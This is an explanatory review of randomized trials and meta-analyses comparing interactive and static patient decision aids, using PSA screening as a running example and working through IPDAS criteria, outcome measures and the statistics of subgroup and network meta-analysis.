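# Interactive versus static patient decision aids in randomized trials, and what they suggest for lay approval of AI actions

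## What patient decision aids are and how trials judge them

A patient decision aid is a tool that states a health decision, gives the options with their benefits and harms, and helps patients work out what matters to them. It can be a leaflet, a booklet, a video, a website or a program. Health agencies, medical societies and specialist publishers make them for decisions where more than one option is medically reasonable and the right one depends partly on the patient. In *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*, Stacey, Lewis and colleagues (2024) gathered 209 randomized trials comparing aids with usual care, meaning what patients get without an aid, and found that the aids performed well. A separate question is whether an interactive aid, which responds to what its user does, works better than a static one, which is the same for everybody. This question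 has recently become relevant outside medicine, because non-experts who use AI systems to act on their behalf are also asked to approve things they cannot fully judge.

Prostate cancer screening is a common test case for decision aids. The PSA test measures prostate-specific antigen, a protein that the prostate releases into the blood. A high level can be a sign of cancer or of something harmless, such as an enlarged prostate. University of Michigan Health's *Prostate Cancer Screening*, an aid from the publisher Healthwise, gives figures from a large European trial that followed men for 13 years. About 6 in 1,000 men die of prostate cancer without PSA testing, and about 5 in 1,000 with it. Diagnoses rise from 68 to 102 in 1,000 with testing. About 27 in 1,000 tested men may get treatment they do not need, which can cause urinary, bowel and erection problems. Of 1,000 tests, about 170 come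 back high, and 129 of those are false alarms.

For nearly 30 years the American Cancer Society told men to discuss PSA testing with a clinician and weigh its benefits and harms, according to The Cancer Letter's *ACS strengthens recommendation for prostate cancer screening* (2026). In November the American Cancer Society (2026) began directly recommending a PSA-based test every two years for men of average risk aged 50 to 69. Clinicians should still make sure that patients understand the benefits, limits and harms before they start. The man of 58 therefore still has a decision to make, but the default is now to be tested.

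A pamphlet gives every reader the same text. *Prostate Cancer Screening: A Decision Guide*, an old leaflet from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, states that if 100 men over 50 take the screening test, 15 will need further tests and 12 of those 15 will turn out not to have cancer.

A video gives him much the same facts at a fixed pace and shows people talking about them. HealthDay News' *Web Tool Aids Men in Prostate Decisions* (2008) describes clips of doctors and patients who disagreed about screening. The Healthwise aid has similar stories in writing. In one, Eric, 56, decides to take the test because he has two children to put through college. In another, Mike, 62, declines it because he does not want a biopsy he could have avoided.

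The interactive version of the Healthwise website takes the man through six steps. He reads the facts, compares the options, and marks how he feels about paired statements, such as wanting to find cancer early and wanting to avoid the side effects of treatment. He then records which way he is leaning and answers three quiz questions, including one on whether a high PSA always means cancer. Finally, he gets a summary to take to his doctor, which lists the concepts he understood and those he may need to review. Every visitor gets the same facts. The *Prostate Cancer Screening* entry in the Ottawa Hospital Research Institute's inventory of aids also lists a paper version.

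### What the standards ask for, and what counts as interactive

The usual definition of a decision aid comes from the International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) Collaboration, which researchers set up in 2003. By the time of the group's *IPDAS Voting Document*, a Cochrane team had compiled more than 500 aids in use or under test, but their quality was hard to judge without agreed criteria. The group holds that an aid should not advise one option over another. It defines the quality of a decision as the extent to which patients choose or receive care that fits their informed and considered values.

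Stacey, Volk and colleagues (2025), in *International Patient Decision Aid Standards Update (IPDAS 5.0)*, set out the current criteria, after a vote by 202 people in 26 countries. To qualify at all, an aid must:

- describe the health condition;
- state the decision;
- identify the audience;
- list the options, including waiting or doing nothing where relevant;
- describe the benefits;
- describe the harms;
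- either ask patients to think about which features matter most to them, or describe what it is like to live with the consequences.

Seven further criteria, plus three for screening, guard against harmful bias, with requirements such as balance, sound evidence and a clear statement of who funded the aid. Other criteria are desirable extras, and *Posttraumatic Stress Disorder Treatment Decision Aid* counts 46 of them.

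No qualifying or anti-bias criterion requires an aid to respond to its user. An explicit values clarification exercise, which helps patients work out which features of the options matter most to them, is optional. The 2025 vote also dropped an older item that gave credit for letting patients choose how to view probabilities. A plain leaflet can meet every requirement, and many published aids of all kinds fall short. In *Appraising the Quality of Patient Decision Aids for Brain and Heart Health*, 24 of 51 aids met all seven general anti-bias criteria. A trial that compares a website with a booklet may therefore be comparing aids of different quality.

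Syrowatka, Krömker and colleagues (2016), in *Features of Computer-Based Decision Aids*, sorted the features of computer aids from 58 studies, and their scheme covers most of what "interactive" has meant in practice:

- **Choosing what to read.** Users open optional detail, a glossary or outside links. They called this content control, and 42 of the 58 studies had it.
- **Tailoring.** The content changes according to facts or preferences the user has entered, such as age, diagnosis or preferred language (38 studies).
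- **Values exercises.** Users weigh, rank or trade off features of the options (31 studies).
- **Feedback.** Users get quiz results, a record of what they have not yet read, a summary of their preferences, or even the option that an algorithm judges to suit them best (36 studies).

The review's search ended in 2013, so it missed the newest decision aids, chatbots that answer patients' typed questions. The review's list of features also included patient stories and social support, but a video can provide both without responding to the viewer. Twenty-three of the 58 studies combined five or all six features, so it is hard to attribute a result to any one feature.

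Online decision aids can be static. *Measuring decision aid effectiveness for end-of-life care* counted ten studies of static online aids and seven of interactive ones. Paper aids can also include questions. The American College of Preventive Medicine's printable PSA guide has boxes for a man's age and for which relatives had prostate cancer, but the next page is the same whatever he writes.

### What the outcomes measure

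The **knowledge** score is the percentage of factual questions about the options that a patient answers correctly, usually reported on a scale of 0 to 100. *Does a decision aid improve informed choice in mammography screening?*, a trial of a breast screening aid, used seven multiple-choice questions, only one of which tested knowledge of a number. The questions included whether a positive result amounts to a diagnosis and whether overtreatment exists.

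There is no standard questionnaire. *Operationalizing and Measuring Informed Choice in Health Care* (Sprosen, Re and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 systematic reviews of such measures, ten of which noted that investigators wrote new instruments even when validated ones existed. Scores from different questionnaires may therefore not be comparable. The questions also tend to follow the aid's own content, which puts patients who never saw it at a disadvantage. And a patient can answer every question correctly without using that knowledge to decide.

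**Accurate risk perception** is a narrower measure of whether the patient's estimate of a probability matches the figure the aid gave. For the man of 58, the right answer to "how many in 1,000 screened men die of prostate cancer within 13 years?" is about 5. That figure may not reflect his own risk. The European trial behind the Healthwise numbers did not include African American men, who are at higher risk, so a Black man could be scored as accurate for giving a figure that does not describe him. Figures also change with longer follow-up, and at 23 years the gap in deaths was about 2 per 1,000 men.

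**Decisional conflict** is self-reported uncertainty about a choice, scored from 0 (none) to 100 (extreme). Annette O'Connor, who also co-led IPDAS, developed the questionnaire. Patients respond to 16 statements, such as "I feel sure about what to choose", on a scale from strongly agree (0 points) to strongly disagree (4 points), and the average is multiplied by 25 (O'Connor, 1993, *User Manual*). Someone who ticks "agree" for every statement scores 25. Someone who ticks "agree" for half and "neither agree nor disagree" for the rest scores 37.5. Researchers quote these two scores as thresholds. People below 25 tend to go ahead with a decision, and people above 37.5 tend to delay it or feel unsure about carrying it out.

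The decisional conflict scale measures how people feel about a decision. One of its 16 statements is "I know the risks and side effects of each option", but the scale doesn't test whether they do. A man who is wrongly certain that a high PSA always means cancer could strongly agree with all 16 statements and score 0, the lowest possible level of conflict. In *Validation of a decisional conflict scale* (1995), O'Connor tested the scale on 909 people deciding about flu vaccination or breast screening and found a correlation of only -0.16 with knowledge scores, which means the two measures share less than 3% of their variation.

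A high score does not always mean the decision aid failed. O'Connor argues that conflict arises when stakes are high and a patient's values favor different options, so a patient who has just understood a hard trade-off might reasonably feel worse for a while. It therefore matters a great deal when the patient fills in the form, but *Decisional Conflict Scale Use over 20 Years* found that most studies did not report at what point in the decision they had measured conflict.

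**Values-choice agreement** is whether the option chosen fits what the patient said mattered. If the man gives most weight to avoiding the side effects of treatment and declines the test, his choice agrees with his values. This outcome is the closest to an aid's purpose, but researchers measure it much less often than knowledge. In one of the reviews that Sprosen and colleagues collected, 36 of 49 trials measured knowledge and 12 measured agreement. Some researchers count matches patient by patient, and others use regression to see whether values predict choices across a group.

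**Informed choice** combines several of these. In the framework of Marteau and colleagues, which the mammography trial used, a choice is informed if the patient has adequate knowledge and acts in line with their attitude, taking part if it is positive and not taking part if it is negative. The result therefore depends on the cutoffs for "adequate" and "positive". *Personalised informed choice on evidence and controversy on mammography screening*, a trial protocol, defines adequate knowledge as 8 right answers out of 13 and a positive attitude as at least 24 on a scale from 6 to 30. If a woman with adequate knowledge scores 23 for attitude, well above the midpoint of 18, and intends to go for screening, her choice counts as uninformed, but with a score of 24 it would count as informed. Sprosen and colleagues conclude that the field still has no consensus on how to define or measure informed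 choice.

**The option chosen** is easy to record, since a man either has the test or does not, but it is the hardest outcome to interpret. If fewer men choose PSA testing after using an aid, the count does not show whether they understood overdiagnosis (the discovery of cancers that would never have caused trouble) or were frightened off a test they would have wanted. Whether a change in choices is good or bad depends on what the patients knew and wanted. The count can also miss changes that cancel out. If ten men decide against the test and ten others decide to have it, the total stays the same although twenty decisions changed. *Decision Aids for Prostate Cancer Screening Choice*, which pooled 19 trials, found no statistically significant association between using an aid and choosing screening, but that alone does not show that the aids failed.

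### Reading the numbers

An invented trial shows how the statistics work. Researchers give 100 men an interactive website and 100 men a booklet. The website group averages 70 on the knowledge quiz, and the booklet group averages 65. The standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average, is 20 in both groups.

The mean difference is 5 points. The **standardized mean difference (SMD)** is that difference divided by the standard deviation, or 5 / 20 = 0.25. Reviewers can use SMDs to pool trials whose quizzes used different scales. However, an SMD is hard to picture, and a trial with unusually similar patients will show a larger SMD for the same gain in points.

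A **95% confidence interval** shows how precise an estimate is. It comes from a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated trials. The standard error of the difference here is 20 × √(2/100), or about 2.8 points, and the interval extends about 1.96 standard errors each way, from -0.5 to 10.5. Because the interval includes zero, the trial is compatible with no difference, but it is equally compatible with a gain of ten points, so "no significant difference" does not mean "the same". With 400 men in each group, the interval would narrow to between 2.2 and 7.8.

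For yes-or-no outcomes, trials report a **risk ratio**. If 60 of the 100 website users and 40 of the 100 booklet readers estimate their risk correctly, the ratio is 60 / 40 = 1.5, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.1 to 2.0. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The ratio would also be 1.5 if only 6 website users and 4 booklet readers out of 100 were correct, so readers need to see the underlying rates too.

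**Heterogeneity** is disagreement between trials. Suppose two more trials of the same size find differences of 1 and 12 points, making the average of the three 6 points. To measure heterogeneity, reviewers take each trial's distance from the average, square it, divide by the squared standard error (8 here) and add up the results: (25 + 1 + 36) / 8 = 7.75. Chance alone would give about 2, one less than the number of trials. The statistic I² is the share of the variation beyond what chance would explain, here (7.75 - 2) / 7.75, or 74%.

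Syrowatka and colleagues found a pooled standardized mean difference of 0.54 for knowledge, with an I² of 84%, and 0.35 for decisional conflict, with an I² of 75%. These averages combine aids that had very different effects, so they are a poor guide to how well a new one will work.

### Three trial designs

The most common question is whether having an aid helps, which trials test by comparing **an aid with usual care**. If men who used a PSA website know more than men who got a general health brochure, the aid improved their knowledge. The website's interactive features may not have contributed, since a good leaflet might have done as much.

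A second common design compares **an interactive aid with richer content to a thinner leaflet**. Developers like it because it tests their new product against what the clinic hands out now, and it is a fair test for a clinic choosing between the two. But it is weak evidence about interactivity. The interactive aid may do better because it has more facts, clearer diagrams or newer figures, and the trial can't separate the effects of those from the effect of interactivity.

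Only a trial that compares the same content in two formats isolates the effect of format. Both groups get the same facts, figures and stories, but one group gets a version that responds to what they do. If website users skip half the optional pages and learn less, that rightly counts against the website, because skipping is part of how people use websites. Tailoring is hard to test this way because it changes the content by definition. The closest fair comparison is between the tailored version and the full, untailored text it draws from.

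Such trials also need to be large. Two decent aids should differ less from each other than either does from no aid, and O'Connor reports that total decisional conflict scores separate groups less consistently when the comparison is with another intervention, with effects of 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. Her team usually plans for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4. By the standard formula, a trial needs about 175 patients per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3, and about 390 for an effect of 0.2. A small trial that finds no difference between formats is therefore weak evidence that they work equally well.

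Randomization matters as much as matched content. *Development of a Decision Aid for Patients With Low-Risk Thyroid Cancer* (O'Neill, Alam and colleagues, 2025) reported average decisional conflict scores of 17 after a paper aid and 12 after a web version, both well under 25. But the patients read the paper aid first, and only 22 answered the web survey, compared with 33 for the paper one. The lower web score could come from the website, from a second look at the same decision, or from the kind of patient who completes a second survey.

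### The 2024 Cochrane review

The largest body of evidence uses the first of these comparisons, an aid against usual care. Cochrane, an organization that publishes systematic reviews of health evidence, first issued its review of decision aids in 2003, and Cochrane's news page on the review reports that more than 90 clinical guidelines refer to it. The 2024 update covers 209 trials, 107,698 participants and 71 different decisions. Its main pooled results are these:

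| Outcome, aid against usual care | Pooled effect (95% confidence interval) | Trials | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, 0 to 100 | 11.90 points higher (10.60 to 13.19) | 107 | 25,492 |
| Accurate risk perception | Risk ratio 1.94 (1.61 to 2.34) | 25 | 7,796 |
| Decisional conflict: feeling uninformed | 10.02 points lower (7.74 to 12.31) | 58 | 12,104 |
| Decisional conflict: unclear about values | 7.86 points lower (6.02 to 9.69) | 55 | 11,880 |
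| Agreement between informed values and choice | Risk ratio 1.75 (1.44 to 2.13) | 21 | 9,377 |
| Clinician controlled the decision | Risk ratio 0.72 (0.59 to 0.88) | 21 | 4,348 |
| Decision regret | 1.23 points lower (3.05 lower to 0.59 higher) | 22 | 3,707 |

Twelve points of knowledge is about one more right answer on an eight-question quiz. Around 25 more patients in every 100 perceived their risks accurately. Ten points on the "feeling uninformed" subscale is less than half a step on the five-step answer scale. Aids that patients used during the consultation added a minute and a half to it. Stacey, Lewis and colleagues rated the evidence as high-certainty for every row except values-choice agreement, which they rated moderate. Values-choice agreement is the outcome closest to the purpose of an aid, but only 21 of the 209 trials contributed to it.

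The self-reported results in the table warrant some caution. In 161 trials, the reviewers could not tell whether patients and staff knew who had received the aid, and a patient who has just used a polished tool may say she feels informed partly because she used it.

None of this ranks one format above another. The review, which no longer includes trials of one aid against another, groups leaflets, videos and websites together and compares them with usual care, which could be general information, a risk assessment, a guideline summary, material on an unrelated topic or nothing at all. Comparing the gains in website trials with those in booklet trials wouldn't show which format works better, because randomization within each trial doesn't balance differences between trials. If a PSA website raised quiz scores by 15 points over usual care and a booklet on knee replacement raised them by 10,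 the patients, the quiz and the usual care would all have differed along with the format.

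## Reviews that pool trials across many health decisions

Reviewers have compared decision aids in two ways. Some pooled trials that randomized patients between two aids, usually a detailed one and a simple one, so these trials mostly test the amount of detail. Others grouped trials of many different aids by feature and compared the groups' average results. This comes closer to testing interactivity, but the evidence is weaker because patients weren't randomized between aids with different features.

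### Detailed aids against simple ones

O'Connor, Rostom and colleagues (1999) found 17 randomized trials for their early review, *Decision aids for patients facing health treatment or screening decisions*. Aids raised knowledge scores by 19 points out of 100 compared with usual care (95% confidence interval 14 to 25). More intensive aids raised them by only 3 points more than simpler ones (0.7 to 5). On an eight-question quiz, 19 points is about one and a half more right answers, and 3 points is about a quarter of one.

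The complex aids reduced decisional conflict more than simple aids did, and patients who used them felt better informed. Satisfaction did not differ, and in the trials on hormone therapy after menopause, women made much the same choices with either kind of aid. O'Connor and colleagues concluded that researchers still had to identify the "essential ingredients" of an aid and the patients who gain most from the complex versions.

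A decision aid could count as "complex" without being interactive. In the list of trials that O'Connor and colleagues published with the review, both hormone therapy trials gave the comparison group a pamphlet on options and outcomes. One trial compared the pamphlet with an audio-guided workbook, and the other compared it with a group lecture that included handouts and a personal decision exercise. Three of the 17 trials tested an interactive videodisc or multimedia program. Two of them compared it with usual care or general information, and only the third, which had 60 patients, compared it with a pamphlet.

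Fifteen years later there were more trials and the gap was a little wider. In the 2014 edition of Cochrane's *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*, detailed aids raised knowledge by 5.5 points more than simple ones (3.9 to 7.2, 19 trials). In 42 other comparisons, the gain over usual care was 13.3 points. In three trials, women who used the detailed aid were also less likely to choose hormone therapy (risk ratio 0.73, 0.55 to 0.98). At that ratio, if 40 in 100 women chose it after a simple aid, about 29 in 100 would choose it after a detailed one.

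So extra detail helps people answer about half a question more on the eight-question quiz, which may simply be because they were told more. The reviewers wrote that little was known about how much detail an aid needs.

Cochrane then stopped pooling these trials. The 2017 edition added 18 trials and removed all 28 that compared detailed with simple aids, "to provide a more focused review". This made sense for clinics deciding whether to use an aid at all, but it removed the trials most relevant to choosing which aid to use. The 2024 edition did not restore them, so Cochrane's latest pooled figure comparing one kind of aid with another comes from a search that ended in June 2012.

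### Sorting computer aids by their features

Sheehan and Sherman (2012), in *Computerised decision aids*, reviewed 28 randomized trials of 26 computer programs. The programs increased knowledge and reduced decisional conflict more than standard consultations and education did, and their effects were similar to those of aids without a computer. Programs that used the computer's interactive features had the more striking effects on knowledge and risk perception. This hints that interactivity helps, although they considered the value of tailoring and values clarification unresolved.

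Syrowatka and colleagues estimated the effects of individual features. Of their 58 studies, 26 were randomized trials they could pool. Computer aids did significantly better than the comparator in 14 of the 18 trials that measured knowledge and in 13 of the 21 that measured decisional conflict. The other trials found no significant difference. The pooled SMD was 0.54 for knowledge (confidence interval 0.36 to 0.71) and 0.35 for decisional conflict (0.23 to 0.48). On a quiz with a standard deviation of 20 points, an SMD of 0.54 is a difference of about 11 points.

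For each feature, they then pooled the trials whose aid had it separately from those whose aid lacked it, and tested whether the two averages differed. They did the same for the components of each feature. In the table, a higher number means a larger benefit over the comparator for both decisional conflict and knowledge.

| Feature or component | Knowledge: SMD with / without (trials) | P | Decisional conflict: SMD with / without (trials) | P |
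|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Content control** | 0.59 / 0.23 (15 / 3) | .008 | 0.39 / 0.29 (14 / 7) | .42 |
| Navigation | 0.47 / 0.59 (7 / 11) | .56 | 0.22 / 0.42 (8 / 13) | .08 |
| Clarity of information | 0.65 / 0.24 (13 / 5) | .03 | 0.46 / 0.23 (12 / 9) | .07 |
| Optional information | 0.76 / 0.38 (7 / 11) | .05 | 0.44 / 0.32 (6 / 15) | .42 |
| Outside resources | 0.63 / 0.51 (6 / 12) | .65 | 0.72 / 0.28 (5 / 16) | .15 |
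| **Tailoring** | 0.40 / 0.71 (10 / 8) | .08 | 0.25 / 0.52 (12 / 9) | .07 |
| To demographics | 0.38 / 0.71 (9 / 9) | .07 | 0.29 / 0.43 (10 / 11) | .31 |
| To clinical condition | 0.36 / 0.69 (8 / 10) | .06 | 0.26 / 0.46 (10 / 11) | .14 |
| To values, preferences and beliefs | 0.31 / 0.59 (3 / 15) | .14 | 0.18 / 0.44 (7 / 14) | .02 |
| **Patient narratives** | 0.43 / 0.65 (8 / 10) | .26 | 0.17 / 0.46 (8 / 13) | .005 |
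| Patient stories | 0.47 / 0.59 (7 / 11) | .54 | 0.20 / 0.39 (5 / 16) | .11 |
| Patients shown weighing options | 0.39 / 0.57 (3 / 15) | .32 | 0.16 / 0.41 (4 / 17) | .01 |
| **Explicit values clarification** | 0.48 / 0.67 (11 / 7) | .42 | 0.36 / 0.36 (13 / 8) | .97 |
| Notebook | 0.59 / 0.53 (3 / 15) | .68 | 0.48 / 0.32 (4 / 17) | .56 |
| Weighting exercises | 0.41 / 0.65 (8 / 10) | .18 | 0.35 / 0.36 (9 / 12) | .89 |
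| Trade-off exercises | 0.58 / 0.53 (3 / 15) | .84 | 0.48 / 0.33 (3 / 18) | .60 |
| Matching oneself to a character | 0.43 / 0.55 (1 / 17) | .47 | 0.33 / 0.36 (1 / 20) | .89 |
| Considering others' perspectives | 0.43 / 0.55 (1 / 17) | .47 | no trials | – |
| **Feedback** | 0.46 / 0.60 (8 / 10) | .40 | 0.32 / 0.39 (11 / 10) | .63 |
| Progress through the aid | no trials | – | 0.62 / 0.35 (1 / 20) | .32 |
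| Quiz results | 0.60 / 0.53 (2 / 16) | .80 | 1.23 / 0.34 (1 / 20) | .07 |
| Summary of preferences | no trials | – | 0.37 / 0.35 (1 / 20) | .93 |
| Best-fitting option | 0.42 / 0.57 (3 / 15) | .44 | 0.45 / 0.33 (4 / 17) | .54 |
| Alert if first choice doesn't fit | 0.17 / 0.60 (2 / 16) | <.001 | 0.24 / 0.37 (2 / 19) | .31 |
| Summary of activity | 0.44 / 0.60 (6 / 12) | .35 | 0.32 / 0.39 (9 / 12) | .62 |
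| **Social support** | 0.58 / 0.50 (10 / 8) | .67 | 0.38 / 0.34 (11 / 10) | .75 |
| Community support | 0.91 / 0.45 (4 / 14) | .14 | 0.50 / 0.33 (4 / 17) | .58 |
| Involving family | 0.50 / 0.54 (3 / 15) | .82 | 0.64 / 0.35 (2 / 19) | .54 |
| Help with talking to the doctor | 0.44 / 0.59 (6 / 12) | .45 | 0.29 / 0.38 (8 / 13) | .46 |

Content control had the best results. Aids that let users choose what to read had an effect on knowledge of 0.59, compared with 0.23 for those that did not, or roughly 12 points compared with 5. The lower figure comes from only three trials. Most of the difference comes from optional detail behind a "learn more" link, which is interactive, and from clarity of information, which covers glossaries, summaries, metaphors, extra diagrams and narration. A good booklet could provide most of these clarity features.

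Aids with navigation, such as menus, search boxes or touchscreens, did worse on both outcomes, though not significantly. This is surprising because navigation is the most basic form of content control. Syrowatka and colleagues suspect a reporting problem. Few computer programs have no navigation at all, so many of the 11 "without" trials in the knowledge analysis probably had a menu that the article didn't mention. If so, the comparison is between articles that describe their menus and articles that don't. The same problem could affect any feature that the reviewers had to identify from a journal article's description of the software.

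Tailoring had the worst results of the interactive features. Tailored aids had a knowledge effect of 0.40, compared with 0.71 for the others, and they also did worse on decisional conflict. The results were in the same direction for all three kinds of tailoring. Syrowatka and colleagues suggest that patients may distrust a personal risk estimate that conflicts with what they already believed or leaves out a factor they think is important. An aid that shows people only the topics they asked for may also give them an incomplete picture. They suggest that tailoring is in this respect the reverse of content control, because the program selects what the patient reads.

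The difference these explanations address may not exist. The two groups differ by 0.31 on knowledge. Their confidence intervals imply standard errors of about 0.11 and 0.14, so the standard error of the difference is √(0.11² + 0.14²), or about 0.18. The confidence interval for the difference therefore runs from about -0.04 to 0.66, which includes zero.

The table contains 55 P values, so if no feature made any difference, about three would fall below .05 by chance. Six do, and one more is exactly .05. Some of these effects may be real, but the tests overlap heavily and it is hard to tell which. The strictest common correction divides .05 by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of about .0009. Only one result would pass, the poor knowledge scores with aids that alert patients when their first choice doesn't fit their stated values, and it comes from two trials.

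Syrowatka and colleagues made no such correction and described their results as "hypothesis-generating". Their advice to developers was firmer. They recommended building in content control and using tailoring and patient stories with caution. Giving people optional detail is unlikely to do harm, but the warning about tailoring has less support.

### How a useless feature can look helpful

The main problem with these comparisons, which more trials would not fix, is that trials with a feature can also differ from those without it in topic, patients, quiz and comparator. Any of these differences can change the SMD.

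Suppose that some developers add an animated nurse who waves at the start of the program and does nothing else. She has no effect on what anyone learns. Every aid, with or without her, has an SMD for knowledge of 0.6 against usual care and 0.2 against a decent leaflet. There are 20 trials, each with 200 patients. Developers who like animation tend to test against usual care, and the others tend to test against a leaflet:

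| | Against usual care | Against a leaflet | Average SMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aids with the nurse | 8 trials, SMD 0.6 | 2 trials, SMD 0.2 | 0.52 |
| Aids without the nurse | 2 trials, SMD 0.6 | 8 trials, SMD 0.2 | 0.28 |

The average with the nurse is (8 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.2) / 10 = 0.52, and without her it is (2 × 0.6 + 8 × 0.2) / 10 = 0.28. She appears to nearly double the benefit, even though the benefit within each column is the same with or without her. With trials of this size, the gap between the averages would usually be statistically significant in a test for subgroup differences. Adding another 20 trials with the same mix of comparators would narrow the confidence interval without correcting the error.

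The same arithmetic can make tailoring look harmful even if it works. A trial that compares a tailored aid with an untailored version will find a smaller SMD than a trial that compares an untailored website with usual care. Of the 58 studies in Syrowatka and colleagues' review, 29 used another aid as the comparator and 18 used usual care, and the subgroup analyses did not separate the two. If the tailoring trials used another aid as the comparator more often than the other trials did, that alone would make tailoring look bad.

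Most of the aids also combined several features, so their separate effects are hard to tell apart. The usual remedy is meta-regression, which estimates the contribution of several trial characteristics at once, but Syrowatka and colleagues judged that 18 or 21 trials were too few for it to give stable results.

Differences between patients can be as misleading as differences between comparators. Gentles, Stacey and colleagues (2013), in *Factors explaining the heterogeneity of effects of patient decision aids on knowledge*, examined 17 trials that measured accurate risk perception. The pooled risk ratio was 1.80, but individual trials ranged from 1.12 to 5.28. The share of the control group that already knew the answer accounted for about half of that variation on a log-odds scale. In the trial with the ratio of 5.28, 10% of the control group gave accurate probabilities. In another, 77% did,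 and the ratio was 1.17. That ratio could not have exceeded 1.3, because 1.3 × 77% is already 100%. The pattern also held for odds ratios, which have no such ceiling. An interactive aid on an obscure topic would therefore seem better than one on a familiar topic.

Gentles and colleagues also found that the type of comparator made no difference, which counts somewhat against the mechanism in the invented example. But none of the comparison groups in their trials received the probabilities they were asked about, so even a good leaflet could not have helped with this outcome. A score for how well each aid presented probabilities accounted for about a quarter of the variation, which suggests that the quality of the content matters too.

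This is why Cochrane's handbook advises reviewers to trust differences observed within trials more than differences between groups of trials. It also condemns running many unplanned subgroup analyses as "data dredging", because anyone who tries enough characteristics will usually find one that seems to explain the results. The textbook chapter *Mistakes in Subgroup Analyses* lists assuming a causal link as a common error.

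### The 2025 network meta-analysis

Stacey, Carley and colleagues (2025) revisited the question with far more data in *The Effect of Patient Decision Aid Attributes on Patient Outcomes*. They started from the 209 trials in the 2024 Cochrane review, of which 149 reported a suitable outcome. They used network meta-analysis, which can compare two treatments that no trial has compared directly if trials have compared each with the same third treatment.

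In a made-up example, aids that give probabilities raise knowledge scores by 13 points over usual care, with a standard error of 1, and aids without probabilities raise them by 9 points, with a standard error of 1.5. The indirect estimate of what probabilities add is 13 - 9 = 4 points. Its standard error combines the uncertainty of both comparisons and is √(1² + 1.5²), or about 1.8, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 7.5. An indirect comparison is always less precise than either of the comparisons behind it.

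When a network includes trials that compare two kinds of aid directly, the method combines their results with the indirect comparisons. This network had no such trials. It compared aids with and without an attribute only through usual care, by subtracting one effect from the other. That subtraction is valid only if the two sets of trials are alike in everything else that affects the result, an assumption that fails in the case of the animated nurse. The analysis therefore relies on the same kind of evidence as a simple subgroup analysis, though its statistics are more sophisticated.

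The results were modest. This analysis is Bayesian, so it reports 95% credible intervals, which have a 95% probability of containing the true value if the model and its starting assumptions are right.

- Aids without probabilities led to knowledge scores 3.9 points lower than aids with them (credible interval 0.03 to 7.7 lower). Other outcomes did not differ.
- Explicit and implicit values clarification gave similar results on every outcome.
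- Presenting information in ways that demand less mental effort made no difference.
- Aids that patients used during the consultation led to knowledge scores 4.3 points lower than aids they used beforehand (1.4 to 7.2 lower), and left them feeling less informed.
- Aids that developers made with patients on the team led to knowledge scores 6.6 points higher than aids that health professionals made alone (1.1 to 12.0 higher).

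Of these findings, the one on values clarification is the most relevant to interactivity, because explicit exercises require the patient to do something, while implicit clarification can consist of a description. On this evidence, adding an exercise has no benefit on average. But *Clarifying Values*, a review of 33 articles on trials that randomized patients to explicit exercises, found a small benefit. Compared with control conditions or implicit methods, the exercises led to about 4 fewer choices per 100 that conflicted with the patient's values, and slightly reduced decisional conflict. An indirect comparison could easily miss a benefit that small.

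The result for probabilities is plausible, since it is hard to answer a question about a number you have never seen, but the interval only just excludes zero. The result for timing shows how much these comparisons can change from one analysis to the next. In the 2017 Cochrane edition, a subgroup analysis found similar gains in knowledge whether patients used the aid before or during the consultation. Only 16 of its 105 trials tested an aid during the consultation, so the newer analysis may have had more data. The trials may also have differed in other ways. For example, patients who use an aid in a ten-minute appointment may face a different kind of decision from those who take one home.

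### Newer reviews of interactive and web-based aids

Wong, Asim and colleagues (2023) narrowed the pool to interactive digital aids for prenatal screening decisions in *Effectiveness of Interactive Digital Decision Aids in Prenatal Screening Decision-making*. They found eight trials with 2,981 women and could pool seven. Interactive aids added to standard care improved knowledge by an SMD of 0.58 (0.26 to 0.90) and reduced decisional conflict by 0.15 (0.05 to 0.25).

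If the standard deviation is 20 points, a standardized difference of 0.58 equals about 12 points of knowledge, which is about what the 2024 Cochrane review found across aids of every format. This comparison is rough because it is between different trials and has the weaknesses described above, but if interactive aids had an obvious advantage, their gain should have been larger.

The disagreement between trials is more informative. Even with one decision and one broad format, I² for knowledge was 94%, so most of the variation must come from something other than whether the aid was interactive. Timing may explain part of it, since the average SMD was 0.77 in trials that tested women immediately and 0.15 in those that tested them later. Wong and colleagues interpret this as knowledge fading, although the two figures come from different trials. They also suspect that the aids differed in quality,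 since only one trial report stated that the developers had followed the IPDAS criteria.

There was little evidence on the other outcomes. Two trials, both from the same Californian researcher, measured risk perception. Women who used the aid were somewhat better at estimating the risk of miscarriage from diagnostic procedures (risk ratio 1.19, 1.04 to 1.36), but the result for the risk of Down syndrome was too imprecise to interpret (1.84, 0.85 to 3.97). One trial measured values-choice agreement, which was 94.2% with the aid. Agreement was already 92.7% without it, which left almost no room for improvement.

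Wong and colleagues excluded trials that compared one aid with another, but one trial in their review, from Hong Kong, came close. All the women received a leaflet and a video, and half also used an interactive program. Of those who used the program, 77% reported having no more questions about Down syndrome screening, compared with 54% of the others. The program added something to the leaflet and video, but the women who used it also had more material and spent longer with it, and they could have had no more questions without knowing the answers.

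The most striking result favoring websites comes from cancer treatment. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Decision Aids on Decision Knowledge, Conflict, and Satisfaction Among Patients*, pooled 30 trials with 4,303 patients. Eleven tested web-based aids, nine tested brochures, nine tested mixtures such as a video with a leaflet, and one used the telephone. For knowledge, the standardized mean difference was 2.43 for web-based aids (1.22 to 3.64), 0.54 for mixtures (0.34 to 0.74) and 0.47 for brochures (0.07 to 0.87). Nearly all the trials compared the aid with usual care.

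The SMD of 2.43 for websites is hard to believe. It would mean that the average person who used a website scored higher than about 99% of the control group, and it is more than four times the 0.54 that Syrowatka and colleagues found for computer aids. Across all formats I² was 95%, and Chen and colleagues describe the web-based results as extremely variable. One or two extreme trials, or errors in extracting their data, seem more likely to explain the result than websites being that effective. Chen and colleagues also say that the formats' confidence intervals overlap substantially, but the printed interval for websites starts at 1.22 and the one for brochures ends at 0.87, so either the description or the figures must be wrong.

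Even if the figures are right, a web-based aid is not necessarily interactive. Chen and colleagues warn that their subgroup findings are observational and that other differences between the trials may explain them.

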